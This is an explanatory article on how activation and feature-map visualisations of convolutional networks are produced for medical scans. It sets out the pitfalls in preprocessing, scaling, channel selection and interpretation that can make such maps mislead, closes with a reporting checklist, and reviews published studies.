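# Activation visualisation for convolutional networks on medical images: what feature maps are shown to represent and where the method misleads

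## What a feature map is and what the pictures are meant to show

Activation visualisation is a set of techniques for inspecting convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are models that analyse images. CNNs came to dominate computer vision after 2012 and spread to radiology and other image-based specialties within a few years. A CNN turns an input image into many intermediate images before it produces an answer, such as a probability of pneumonia. Researchers display these intermediate images, or build other pictures from the same numbers, to find out what the network has learned from its training scans. The techniques come from work on ordinary photographs, and medical researchers adopted them largely unchanged.

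### From pixels to feature maps

A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel, often on a scale from 0 to 255. A CT or MRI volume adds a third dimension. The first layer of a CNN applies filters to these numbers through an operation called convolution. A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of numbers, typically three by three (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018, *Convolutional neural networks*). The software lays the filter over one corner of the scan, multiplies each filter number by the pixel beneath it, and records the sum of the products. It then shifts the filter, usually by one pixel, and repeats until it has covered the scan.

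A small case shows what it does. Take a filter whose three rows all read −1, 0, 1, and a patch of scan whose three rows all read 0, 0, 0, 9, 9. The patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, with a vertical edge between. The filter fits onto it in three positions:

| Columns under the filter | Pixels in each row | Sum for one row | Sum for all three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
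| 2 to 4 | 0, 0, 9 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 9, 9 | 9 | 27 |

The output is 0, 27, 27, which is zero over the uniform dark area and large wherever the filter straddles the edge. If the patch is mirrored, so that its rows read 9, 9, 0, 0, 0, the output becomes −27, −27, 0. Most CNNs then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. This removes the mirrored edge from the filter's output, so the network needs another filter, with the signs reversed, to detect it. Black on a displayed map can therefore mean either a featureless region or a strong edge in the opposite direction to the one the filter detects.

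The outputs of ReLU are called activations, and the grid of activations from one filter is a feature map. A filter together with its output is a channel, which many papers call a unit or, loosely, a neuron. A layer has many channels, often hundreds. From the second layer on, each filter takes input from all the feature maps in the previous layer, so a deeper channel can respond to combinations of features, such as two edges that meet at a corner.

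The network shrinks its maps between some of the layers by pooling. The most common form, max pooling, divides a map into small blocks, usually two by two, and keeps only the largest activation in each. Pooling makes the result less sensitive to small shifts in position and widens the receptive field, the part of the scan that can influence one cell of a map. With three-by-three filters, a cell in the first layer depends on a block of 3 × 3 pixels. After one round of two-by-two pooling and a second convolution, a cell depends on 8 × 8 pixels, and after many layers it depends on a large part of the image. The last layers usually drop the grid and combine everything into one score per diagnosis.

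Nobody writes the filters by hand. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and a set of labelled scans. For each batch of scans the software computes a loss, *L*, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels, and then adjusts every filter number *w* a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

*w* := *w* − *α* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *α* sets the size of the step. In a classification task the label usually attaches to the whole image. It states that a patient has pneumonia, without stating which shadow on the film is the evidence, so training favours any pattern that lowers the loss, whatever its medical standing.

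Labelled scans are scarce because labelling takes radiologists' time. Many medical networks are therefore first trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, which Yamashita and colleagues put at 1.4 million images in 1,000 classes. Researchers then fine-tune the network by replacing its final layers and continuing training on medical images, sometimes holding the early layers fixed. An edge filter in the first layer of a fine-tuned chest X-ray network may well come from the ImageNet training, so finding it in a feature map is poor evidence that the network has learned anything about chests.

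### Three kinds of picture

A feature map displayed as a greyscale image shows where in a scan one channel responded. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, showed all 256 maps of their network's fifth layer at once in a grid. Each map had only 13 × 13 cells for an input 227 pixels wide, so each cell corresponded to roughly 17 pixels of the input's width. Such a map looks much more precise than it is when enlarged and laid over a scan.

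A synthesised image is meant to show the input that would activate a channel most. The software doesn't use a patient's scan, but starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the channel's activation until a pattern appears.

Researchers use a class heatmap, a coloured overlay on the scan, to find out which regions contributed to a particular output. The software weights each feature map in one layer by its relevance to one diagnosis, adds the weighted maps together, and enlarges the result to cover the scan. CAM and Grad-CAM are the best-known methods. Class heatmaps are a type of attribution map, also called a saliency map, which scores the regions of one image by their importance to one output.

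Each kind of picture leaves out information that the others are meant to give. A heatmap centred on the base of the left lung shows a location, but the reader must still guess whether the tissue, the heart border or a wire mattered there. A feature map can be bright over a tumour even when its channel hardly affects the diagnosis, and a synthesised image may resemble nothing that occurs in a patient.

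Authors use the term "feature visualisation" in different ways, so a medical paper that uses it may contain any of the three pictures. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues (2017) reserve the term for generated examples of what a network or part of it responds to, and they complain that others have also used it for attribution. Yamashita and colleagues apply it to methods that reveal which features the feature maps pick out.

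### The early work and the edges-to-parts hierarchy

Synthesising an image is the oldest method of visualising what units beyond the first layer respond to. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) searched for the input that most strongly activated a chosen unit. Their networks were not convolutional, and they used small images, either handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 × 12. The search mostly arrived at the same pattern from nine random starting points, which surprised them because the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. When they enlarged the patches to 20 × 20 pixels, the results were no longer consistent. They suspected that the method worked only because the data were simple, though they expected convolutional networks to cope better with large images.

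Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), started from real photographs. They picked one strong activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels, using a record of where each maximum had been found during max pooling. The result is a partial image showing the structure in the photograph that produced the activation. For a sample of channels, they showed the images for the nine strongest activations side by side. In the second layer they found corners and combinations of edge and colour; in the third, textures such as mesh; in the fourth, parts typical of a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs; and in the fifth, whole objects in varying poses. The pictures also revealed gaps and artefacts in the first two layers of an earlier network. After Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and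 stride, the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses in 16.5 per cent of cases, down from 18.1 per cent.

Yosinski and colleagues built software that displayed feature maps live from a webcam, so a user could move an object and watch the maps change. Olah and colleagues later produced much cleaner synthesised images for every channel of GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of their article, gives the best-known version of the hierarchy, in which the network first detects edges, then builds textures from edges, patterns from textures, and parts of objects from patterns.

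Medical authors repeat this sequence as settled fact. *Automated detection of COVID-19 through convolutional neural network using chest x-ray images* states that the first layer always learns edges, lines and colour, and that deeper layers identify complex features "like pathological lesions". The claim about lesions is an analogy with the dogs' faces in Zeiler and Fergus's work. Their network was trained on a thousand classes of everyday object, many with distinctive parts. Training a network to separate two kinds of chest X-ray may not lead it to build up lesions piece by piece in the same way.

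The account has needed revision even for photographs. From 2018 an influential line of work held that CNNs trained on ImageNet depend mainly on texture, whereas people depend on shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested this by removing one kind of information at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. A standard CNN kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 83 per cent when they shuffled the tiles of a coarse grid, which destroys the overall outline. With a finer grid, which also breaks up local shape, it kept 28 per cent, while human volunteers kept 76. Newer training methods raised the network's figure to 62. This suggests that the older networks relied on small pieces of shape and made little use of how the pieces fit together. The picture of a dog's face in layer four may therefore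 be accurate even if the network has nothing like a radiologist's grasp of an organ's outline. Burgert and colleagues also found that the balance differs by field, with medical models relying most on colour, which greyscale radiographs lack.

### Why medicine took the method up

A CNN's output does not include the reasons for its prediction. This matters more in medicine than in sorting photographs, where a right answer reached for the wrong reason does little harm. *AI in Medical Imaging Informatics* states that users must be able to check that predictions rest on appropriate representations and do not come from overfitting, the memorising of quirks in the training data.

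Cenek, Hu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Survey of Image Processing Techniques for Brain Pathology Diagnosis* that if a radiologist could follow how simple image characteristics combine into a diagnosis, pictures of feature maps might reveal something new about the disease. They had in mind a tool that Yosinski and colleagues had built for webcams and photographs, but they reported no medical trial of it. They also conceded that the filters alone do not explain which image characteristics the final classifier used.

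*Deep learning in rare disease*, a study of brain lesions in tuberous sclerosis, recommends graphical indications of the network's decisions partly because they help users gain confidence in it. This aim can conflict with verification, since a convincing picture can raise confidence whether or not the network is reliable.

### Four claims about a channel

Suppose a channel in a chest X-ray network is bright over the collapsed lung in several X-rays showing pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and is captioned "detects pneumothorax". The caption can mean four things, and each needs its own evidence.

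The most modest claim is that the channel responds to the feature. Feature maps can support this, especially when researchers vary the input. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel in the fifth layer that responded to faces, although ImageNet has no face class. The response followed a face as it moved in front of the camera and persisted through changes in scale, pose and lighting. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and found that activity in a feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the structure their projection had picked out. Medical papers more often show only a few scans, without such tests. *Classification of Lung Disease in Children by Using Lung Ultrasound Images* calls feature maps "presence maps of learned visual concepts", which assumes that the concept is already known.

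A stronger claim is that the channel responds *only* to that feature. A few strongly activating examples cannot establish this, because any exceptions would be among the images not shown. One channel studied by Yosinski and colleagues responded most strongly to dogs' faces, but it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket, although none of the nine training images that activated it most contained flowers. Olah and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and they take such mixtures as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis. A "pneumothorax channel" could also respond to skin folds or the edge of a shoulder blade, and only a search through many ordinary films would reveal this.

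Another claim is that the network's output depends on the channel. Researchers test this directly by ablation, in which they silence the channel, usually by fixing its activations, and measure the change in output. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in several image classifiers and compared the loss of accuracy with each channel's class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the rest. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance, since channels with no clear class preference mattered as much to overall accuracy as channels with one.

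Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a channel, because a channel that matters greatly to one class may barely change the average across many. When they measured accuracy class by class, they found that highly selective units were crucial for particular classes. The relationship is loose, however. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any one class, and many selective units were unimportant to every class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that silencing channels one at a time cannot show whether a network benefits from having selective channels at all. In a separate experiment,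 they penalised selectivity during training and found that networks could do without it and in some cases performed better. Zhou and colleagues seem right that overall accuracy can hide a channel's importance to one class, but neither side's results justify judging a channel's importance by how clear its picture looks.

The last claim is that the feature is medically valid, and no measurement inside the network can determine whether this is true. *Deep learning in rare disease* describes a chest X-ray model that classified films as pneumothorax because they contained a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube to treat the condition, so it predicts the label well but is useless for finding patients who still need treatment. A channel that responded only to chest tubes and determined the model's output would pass every test described so far, and rejecting it would require knowing what the tubes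 are for.

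## How sample scans are run through a trained network

Even the modest claim that a channel responds to a feature depends on maps that another researcher should be able to reproduce. Computing the maps takes only a few lines of code, but most of what can change their appearance happens when the scan is prepared and when the recorded numbers are converted into brightness.

### Fixing the network

The researcher loads the trained weights and keeps them fixed. The network must also be in inference mode, which is a separate setting. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, a network starts in training mode by default, and PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) explains that some components behave differently in the two modes.

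Batch normalisation rescales each channel using a mean and a variance. In training mode, it computes these from the scans in the current batch, so one patient's feature map depends on which other patients are in that batch. In inference mode, it uses averages stored during training.

Dropout also depends on the mode. During training it sets randomly chosen activations to zero, which discourages the network from relying on any single one. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili, 2026) describes a network trained on cross-sectional images of the retina. After the last convolutional block, it uses a form of dropout that blanks whole feature maps, each with a probability of 0.25. A researcher who recorded that output in training mode would find about 64 of the 256 maps black, with a different set each time, and might conclude that those channels had learned nothing.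 Turning off gradient calculation, which many scripts do to save memory, does not change the mode.

A good test of the set-up is to rerun some scans with saved predictions and compare the scores. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found that small differences in arithmetic between two computing environments changed 0.18 per cent of one model's decisions. They therefore took all their decisions and maps from the same recomputed outputs. Otherwise, the caption for a borderline scan may say "correctly classified" when the network misclassified it in the run that produced the map.

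### Choosing the scans

The scans should come from patients whose images were not used in training. Chapagai and colleagues split ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), by patient, which left 21,834 test images from 6,161 people. Sherifi and colleagues split their retinal images individually, so pictures of the same eye may be in both the training and test sets. They warn that this may inflate their accuracy figure. It also makes any interpretation of the feature maps less reliable, since a channel may respond to peculiarities of an eye that was in the training data.

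A useful set of sample scans includes normal and diseased cases, some that the network misclassified, and some with tubes, wires or lettering. Published figures omit normal scans more often than the other kinds, and without them readers cannot tell whether a channel that is bright over diseased lung is also bright over healthy lung.

A set of sample images can be unrepresentative by accident. Sherifi and colleagues illustrated class heatmaps with four correct and four misclassified images from the first ten batches of their test set. The files were sorted by diagnosis, so all eight images showed the same disease, an abnormal growth of blood vessels beneath the retina. They report this and limit their conclusions accordingly, but a random draw would have avoided it. Chapagai and colleagues used a stricter rule for their main illustration. Among the lesions that the network had correctly reported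 and a radiologist had boxed, they chose the one whose heatmap concentration on the chest was closest to the median. Such a rule prevents researchers from choosing the best-looking case, but it excludes errors by design, so they need a second rule to select examples of those.

The number of scans limits what can be concluded from the maps. If a channel is bright over the finding in all ten of ten randomly chosen scans, it could still miss the finding in a quarter of cases. A channel that fails on a proportion *p* of scans with the finding has a (1 − *p*)¹⁰ chance of showing no failure in ten, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 0.26.

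### Matching the training preprocessing

The network's filters were fitted to pixel values on a particular scale, so the same scan on another scale gives different feature maps. Hospitals store scans in DICOM format, with pixel values that aren't yet display brightness. For X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, Chapagai and colleagues first applied the modality lookup table, which converts the scanner's stored values to standard ones, and then the value-of-interest table, which selects the range to display. They inverted the files marked MONOCHROME1, in which low values mean white. They then rescaled the values to the range 0 to 255 and resized each image to 320 × 320 pixels. Their network had started from ImageNet weights and took colour images as input, so they copied the grey image into three channels and normalised it with ImageNet's statistics.

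Leaving out the inversion would turn every light-to-dark edge into a dark-to-light one, and edge channels would respond on the wrong side of each rib. The software would give no error, and the maps would still look like a chest. The wrong image size can also go unnoticed. MathWorks' *Visualize Activations of a Convolutional Neural Network*, a MATLAB tutorial, notes that a network trained on 227-pixel images will accept larger ones and return larger maps, although it was not trained to recognise objects of that size.

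For CT scans, researchers also choose an intensity window, the range to which values are clipped. CT values are in Hounsfield units, a density scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) compared two networks that had learned from CT scans and radiology reports. They clipped the values to between −1,000 and 200 for one network and between −1,000 and 1,000 for the other, then scaled both ranges to −1 to 1. Soft tissue at 50 units enters the first network as 0.75 and the second as 0.05. Bone at 700 units enters the first as 1, the same as anything else above 200, and the second as 0.7. If a researcher ran the same scan through both networks, differences between their feature maps could come entirely from the window.

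### Recording the layers

Two common ways to get a layer's output are to attach a hook and to build a sub-model. A hook is a function that runs whenever the layer produces an output, and PyTorch lists visualising activations among its uses. A sub-model takes the same input as the original network but returns the intermediate results. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the online textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, builds one from a small network that separates cats from dogs, and gets nine arrays from one photograph, one for each convolution and pooling layer.

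A sub-model can return the wrong output without raising an error. PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection* describes a tool that accepts a shortened layer name such as "layer4" and returns the output of the last operation in that layer. The documentation warns that this may not be the output the user wanted. The tool also discards everything after the last requested layer, so a researcher who wants the prediction from the same run must request the final output too.

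Feature maps look different depending on whether they are recorded before or after ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The MathWorks tutorial shows both for a photograph of a face, and the maps recorded after ReLU pick out the facial features much more clearly. Some network code applies ReLU in place, overwriting the earlier values in memory, so a hook should store a copy of them.

Later layers give coarser maps that locate features less precisely, but MathWorks' *Visualize Features of a Convolutional Neural Network* notes that they have larger receptive fields, so each value reflects more of the surrounding scan. Choosing the layers before looking at any maps removes one opportunity to search for a pleasing result.

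The procedure as a whole, with the display range fixed in advance, is short:

```
load the trained weights
switch the network to inference mode
attach a recorder to each chosen layer

# 1. Set one display range per channel
for each scan in the reference set:        # many held-out scans
    x = training_preprocessing(scan)
    run the network on x
    for each channel k:
        store the peak of map k
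for each channel k:
    top[k] = 99th percentile of its stored peaks
    if top[k] is 0: list k as inactive and skip it

# 2. Draw the maps
for each scan in the display set:          # chosen by a written rule
    x = training_preprocessing(scan)
    score = run the network on x
    for each selected channel k:
        A = copy of map k
        save A, its peak, its mean and the score
        B = clip(A / top[k], 0, 1)
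        B = enlarge B to the size of x, without smoothing
        draw x, B, and B over x, with a scale in units of A

# 3. Repeat step 2 with altered scans, then
#    both steps with a randomly initialised network
```

The code assumes maps recorded after ReLU, which have no negative values.

### One radiograph through DenseNet-121

DenseNet-121 is a network with four "dense blocks". Within a block, each layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it and adds 32 channels of its own. Chapagai and colleagues trained it to score 14 chest findings. A frontal chest X-ray enters as 320 × 320 pixels and shrinks as follows:

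| Output of | Grid | Channels | Pixels between neighbouring cells | Widest receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 160 × 160 | 64 | 2 | 7 |
| Dense block 1 | 80 × 80 | 256 | 4 | 59 |
| Dense block 2 | 40 × 40 | 512 | 8 | 255 |
| Dense block 3 | 20 × 20 | 1,024 | 16 | 1,031 |
| Dense block 4 | 10 × 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 2,071 |

The network halves the width of the grid five times, from 320 pixels in the input to 10 cells in the last block. If the film shows an area 40 centimetres wide, neighbouring cells in the last block are 4 centimetres apart. A nodule 1 centimetre across is 8 pixels wide in the input, but only a quarter of the width of one cell in the last block.

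The receptive field grows much faster than the step. Each three-by-three convolution widens it by twice the current distance between cells, and the last block has 16 such convolutions, which add 16 × 2 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. The final receptive field is 2,071 pixels wide, more than six times the width of the image, so any pixel can in principle influence any cell. Pixels close to the cell's position usually have more effect, but a bright cell over the heart does not prove that the heart made it bright, because a letter marker in the corner of the film could have contributed.

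After the last block, the network averages each map into one number and computes each finding's score as a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages, plus a constant. A channel's contribution to a score is therefore its average multiplied by its weight for that finding. If a map has the value 20 in one cell and 0 in the other 99, its average is 0.2, and with a weight of 0.05 for "nodule" it adds 0.01 to the nodule score. The map would look striking in a figure even though the channel had almost no effect on the score.

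Chapagai and colleagues ran each X-ray through the network twice, once as it was and once mirrored, and averaged the two probabilities. Each scan therefore has two sets of feature maps, and those from the unmirrored image alone don't fully account for the published probability.

### Scaling the maps

Activations after ReLU have no upper limit and a screen does, so the software has to rescale them. The usual method is min–max scaling:

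*A*′ = (*A* − min *A*) / (max *A* − min *A*)

If the minimum and maximum come from each map separately, the strongest cell of every map turns white, and a channel that peaks at 0.02 looks as bright as one that peaks at 20. Take two channels from the same layer. On a varied set of scans, the highest peak is 20 for channel P and 0.02 for channel Q, and the minimum is always zero. The brightness of the strongest cell then depends on where the range came from:

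| Map | Raw peak | Range of this map alone | Range of this channel over all scans | Range of the whole layer over all scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, scan with pneumonia | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P, normal scan | 0.02 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Q, scan with pneumonia | 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

With separate ranges, P seems to respond to normal lung as strongly as to pneumonia. A range shared across scans corrects this. A range shared across the whole layer also shows that Q's activations are tiny, but Q may still be important, because the next layer may multiply them by a large weight. The MathWorks tutorial first shows all 64 channels of a layer on one scale and explains that a mostly grey tile means a weak response. It then enlarges one channel and, without mentioning the change of scale, stretches it to its own range, which removes the information about response strength.

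*Visual-TCAV* (2024) presents a method for mapping how strongly each part of an image matches a named concept, and compares several ways of scaling the maps. Scaling each image's map by its own minimum and maximum could do about as well as the alternatives on images that contained the concept, but it substantially raised the displayed activation on images that did not. A figure showing only images with the concept would therefore not reveal the problem.

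Extreme values also distort the scaled map. If a metal marker drives one cell to 200, a lung response of 20 drops to a tenth of full brightness. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that outliers can leave everything else in the map looking roughly equally important. In maps that contain negative numbers, a low outlier can make nearly the whole image look bright. If the background is 0, an object is 1 and a single cell is −9, min–max scaling sets the background to 0.9 and the object to 1. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports that unusually low minima are not rare in class heatmaps, and that they often cause almost the entire image to count as the object.

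The obvious remedy is to use one range for the whole set of scans. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends this for attribution maps, with the set's 99th percentile rather than its maximum as the top of the range, to limit the influence of outliers. On a 10 × 10 feature map, a channel that responds in a single cell in one scan out of five is active in only 0.2 per cent of all cells, so its 99th percentile is zero. Taking the percentile of the scans' peak values instead, as in the pseudocode, avoids this.

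*CHiQPM* (2025) dims the maps of features that are weakly active. It scales each map to its own maximum, then multiplies it by min(*f*/*μ*, 1), where *f* is the feature's activation on this image and *μ* is its average over the images in which it is active. A feature at a tenth of its average activation therefore appears at a tenth of the brightness. This works well for comparing one channel across patients, but it doesn't show how that channel compares with other channels.

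### Enlarging, clipping and overlaying

To lay a 10 × 10 map over the X-ray, the software has to turn 100 numbers into 102,400 pixels. Copying each number into a 32 × 32 pixel square leaves visible blocks, which show how little the layer records about position. Bilinear enlargement, which Chapagai and colleagues used for their heatmaps, blends neighbouring values and turns one active cell into a blurred spot that fades out over 64 pixels. The spot has a centre and a soft outline, much like a nodule, so a radiologist may well read its shape as information about the lesion, although the shape comes entirely from the interpolation. Bicubic enlargement can also overshoot and put a dark rim around a bright spot.

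Clipping sets every value beyond a limit to that limit. On a scale from 0 to 20 with a floor of 4, a response of 3 appears black. If a patient has two patches of pneumonia and a channel's response is 18 over one and 3 over the other, the channel appears to respond to only the first. Floors also make channels look more selective, because the weak responses they hide are often to unrelated structures.

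Clipping high values removes differences between strong responses. The code in Deep Learning with Python subtracts each map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and clips values more than about two standard deviations from the mean. In a map with one cell at 20, one at 10 and 98 at zero, both active cells get the maximum value of 255, although one response is twice the other. The inactive cells get 119, so they appear at nearly half brightness. The code works well for its intended purpose, making a grid of channels easy to browse, but it isn't suitable for comparing response strengths.

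A coloured overlay mixes the map with the scan, so bone and metal, which are bright in the scan, can make the colour over them look stronger. Readers can check for this effect if the map is also printed on its own beside the overlay, with a scale in the original units.

### Selecting channels

With 1,024 channels in the last block, a paper can show only a few, and how they were chosen may matter more than anything in the pictures. Suppose ten scans each have a finding in either the left or the right lung, and the network's channels are unrelated to the finding. Each channel will be brightest on the correct side half the time by chance. The chance of being correct on all ten scans is 1 in 1,024, so on average one channel in the block will manage it. Someone who searched the whole block and printed that channel would have a convincing figure, even though the channel has nothing to do with the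 finding. Choosing channels on one set of scans and displaying them on another protects against this.

Published examples use various rules, or none, to choose which channels to show. The MathWorks tutorial picks the channel with the single highest activation, which favours channels with large values and can let one extreme cell decide the choice. *Transfer Learning with Deep Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) for Pneumonia Detection* (Rahman, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2020) also shows the strongest channel for each of four networks. In a deeper layer, the tutorial finds the strongest channel less interesting than some others and moves on to two that "might be activating on eyes". This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, provided it is then tested on new images.

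Sherifi and colleagues displayed 16 channels from each of eight layers, 128 out of 960, and gave no rule for choosing them. They observed that none of the 128 was uniformly inactive. In the last layer, they showed 16 of 256 channels. If 13 of the 256 were uniformly inactive, a random sample of 16 would miss all 13 about 42 per cent of the time.

Another MathWorks example shows the first 12 channels of a layer. In most networks the channel numbering is arbitrary, so this is a fair but small sample. In DenseNet, however, each block places the channels it receives ahead of the ones it adds, so the first 512 of the 1,024 channels in the last block are carried over from the previous stage. The first 12 would therefore show nothing that the last block had computed.

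### Slices from a 3D scan

A feature map of a CT or MRI volume is also a volume, but a printed figure usually shows only one slice of it. Choosing the slice where the channel is most active will produce a bright patch in every patient, including healthy ones. The slice with the largest cross-section of the tumour gives a fairer test of whether the channel responds to the tumour, but it can't show a stronger response to the spine ten slices lower. A row of evenly spaced slices on one brightness scale, with a plot of the peak activation in every slice, shows both the response to the tumour and any stronger response elsewhere. Projecting the maximum through the whole volume onto one picture saves space but loses depth, so a response behind the tumour seems to lie on it.

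Li and colleagues resampled chest CT scans to voxels of 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 millimetres and, for evaluation, cropped a block of 192 × 192 × 96 voxels from the centre of a 240 × 240 × 120 canvas. The network never received the outer 36 millimetres on each face, so tissue there has no activations, and an overlay that ignores the offset will misplace every response by 36 millimetres. They enlarged their low-resolution heatmaps by trilinear interpolation, which blends values between slices as well as within them. If neighbouring cells in a network's feature map are 16 slices apart, as they would be after four halvings of resolution, they are 48 millimetres apart in the body, and the colour on any one slice is mostly a blend of values centred on other slices.

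### Controls and a reporting checklist

Some of the structure in a feature map comes from the scan and the convolution itself rather than from training. A filter with random weights still responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, so an untrained network produces maps with recognisable ribs and a heart border. Running the same scans through a copy of the network with random weights shows how much of the structure appears without training. The two networks may produce activations of very different sizes, so each needs its own display range for this comparison.

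A randomisation test for feature maps has to randomise the convolutional layers. Chapagai and colleagues replaced the final scoring layer of their DenseNet with random weights, and the average rank correlation between the new heatmaps and the originals was only 0.03. The heatmaps changed because the scoring layer supplies their weights. Feature maps come from earlier in the network, so they would not change at all in this test. For a fine-tuned network, the ImageNet version from before medical training is a second useful control. If a channel gives the same map in both versions, training on the X-rays had no visible effect on that map.

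To test what a channel responds to, a researcher can alter one thing in a scan, such as a nodule or a letter marker, make a change of the same size elsewhere, and compare the effects on the channel's activations. The MathWorks tutorial does a simple version of this with a second photograph of the same face with one eye closed. It concludes that the two channels it examines respond to individual eyes and, to some extent, the area around the mouth. But its code scales the maps from each photograph separately, so if closing the eye had halved every activation in both channels, the maps would have looked the same as those from the first photograph.

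To repeat a published map, or to dispute it, a reader needs the following details:

| Item | What to report | Example for the DenseNet-121 case |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Weights used, inference mode, any averaging over mirrored copies | Final weights, inference mode, upright image only |
| Scans | Number, how the authors chose them, and whether the split was by patient | 40 at random from test patients: 10 normal, 10 diseased, 10 misclassified, 10 with devices |
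| Preprocessing | Every step from the stored file to the input | DICOM tables, inversion, 320 × 320 bicubic, ImageNet statistics |
| Layer | Exact name, grid size, before or after ReLU | Dense block 4, 10 × 10, after the final ReLU |
| Channels | Number shown, number available, selection rule | 12 of 1,024, largest contribution to the nodule score on a separate set of scans |
| Scaling | Source of the range, clipping limits, raw peak of each map | 0 to the 99th percentile of the channel's peaks over 1,000 scans |
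| Enlargement | Method, and the map at its original size | Square blocks, with the 10 × 10 grid alongside |
| Slice (3D only) | Selection rule and any cropping | Not applicable |
| Untrained control | Which layers received random weights | All convolutional layers, same scans |
| Altered scans | What changed, and the comparison change | Nodule covered; equal patch covered in the other lung; same display range |

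## What researchers report when they look at feature maps

In medical studies of feature maps, researchers usually train a network, display its maps for one or a few scans, and name the structures they recognise. In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification*, Van Molle, De Strooper and colleagues (2018) were more thorough than most. They went through every channel and reported both favourable and unfavourable findings.

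### A skin-lesion network, channel by channel

Their network had eight convolutional layers and separated benign from malignant lesions in dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. The training set held 12,838 images from the public ISIC archive, only 928 of them malignant. They started from random weights because, they argued, a network trained on everyday photographs would contain many useless filters for things like cats and dogs. On 600 test images, 117 of them malignant, the AUROC was 0.75, meaning that the network scored a malignant image higher than a benign one three times in four. This performance is modest, which matters when interpreting maps that look sensible.

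Van Molle and colleagues enlarged each map to the size of the skin photograph and overlaid it in green. They looked for matches with features dermatologists check, such as asymmetry, border, colour and structure. They did the matching themselves and describe no separate reading by dermatologists. They found the most to interpret in the last two convolutional layers, which have 64 channels each.

Van Molle and colleagues found that some channels responded to the edge of the lesion, one to its lower edge and another to its left. Others were bright over darker areas inside the lesion. One channel responded to pale skin and another to pinkish skin with vessel-like structures. The researchers related both to dermatologists' habit of considering skin type, since fair skin burns more easily. A channel in the last layer responded to hair, which has no bearing on the diagnosis, and several more responded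 to reflections, gel on the skin and rulers in the picture. No channel precisely marked globules or dots, which dermatologists do look for. The researchers stated that their visualisations did not establish a causal relation between these features and the network's output.

Even so, their medical interpretation goes beyond what the maps show in two places. An irregular border is a warning sign, but a channel that responds to the left edge of a lesion may be responding only to the change from light skin to dark, which also occurs at the edge of a harmless mole. They also took activity over dark areas as a sign of uneven colour, although a uniformly dark mole might activate the same channels.

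The network's design may explain why asymmetry is missing from their list of findings. Assuming the usual two-by-two pooling, each cell in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch 68 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, so no single cell can compare the two halves of a lesion that fills most of the image. The fully connected layers could still measure asymmetry, but they have no feature maps to display.

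### Edges early, sparse responses late

Researchers have described a similar progression through the layers for other kinds of scan. In *A Deep Dive into Understanding Tumor Foci Classification using Multiparametric MRI*, Zong, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a network with four convolutional layers to separate clinically significant prostate cancers from other lesions. They averaged all the maps in each layer for 12 randomly chosen lesions. The averages showed edges in the first layer, whole organs in the second, variation within the prostate in the third, and only the suspicious area in the fourth.

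*Classification of Lung Disease in Children by Using Lung Ultrasound Images* presents feature maps from Inception-v3, a large standard network, for one image of a lung with bronchiolitis. The first layer highlighted edges, background and contours. Deeper layers highlighted small consolidations (patches of airless lung) and B-lines, the vertical streaks typical of the disease. Many maps in the last layers were blank.

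Sagar's 2020 master's thesis, *Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined networks that separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls on brain MRI. The first layer kept nearly the whole image. The brain was recognisable in the second layer but not the third. According to Sagar, the fourth layer held more information about the class than about the image. Sherifi and colleagues described a similar progression in the 128 retinal maps they displayed, with edges and retinal boundaries in layers 1 and 2, textures and oval shapes in 3 and 4, more localised responses in 5 and 6, and sparse responses in 7 and 8.

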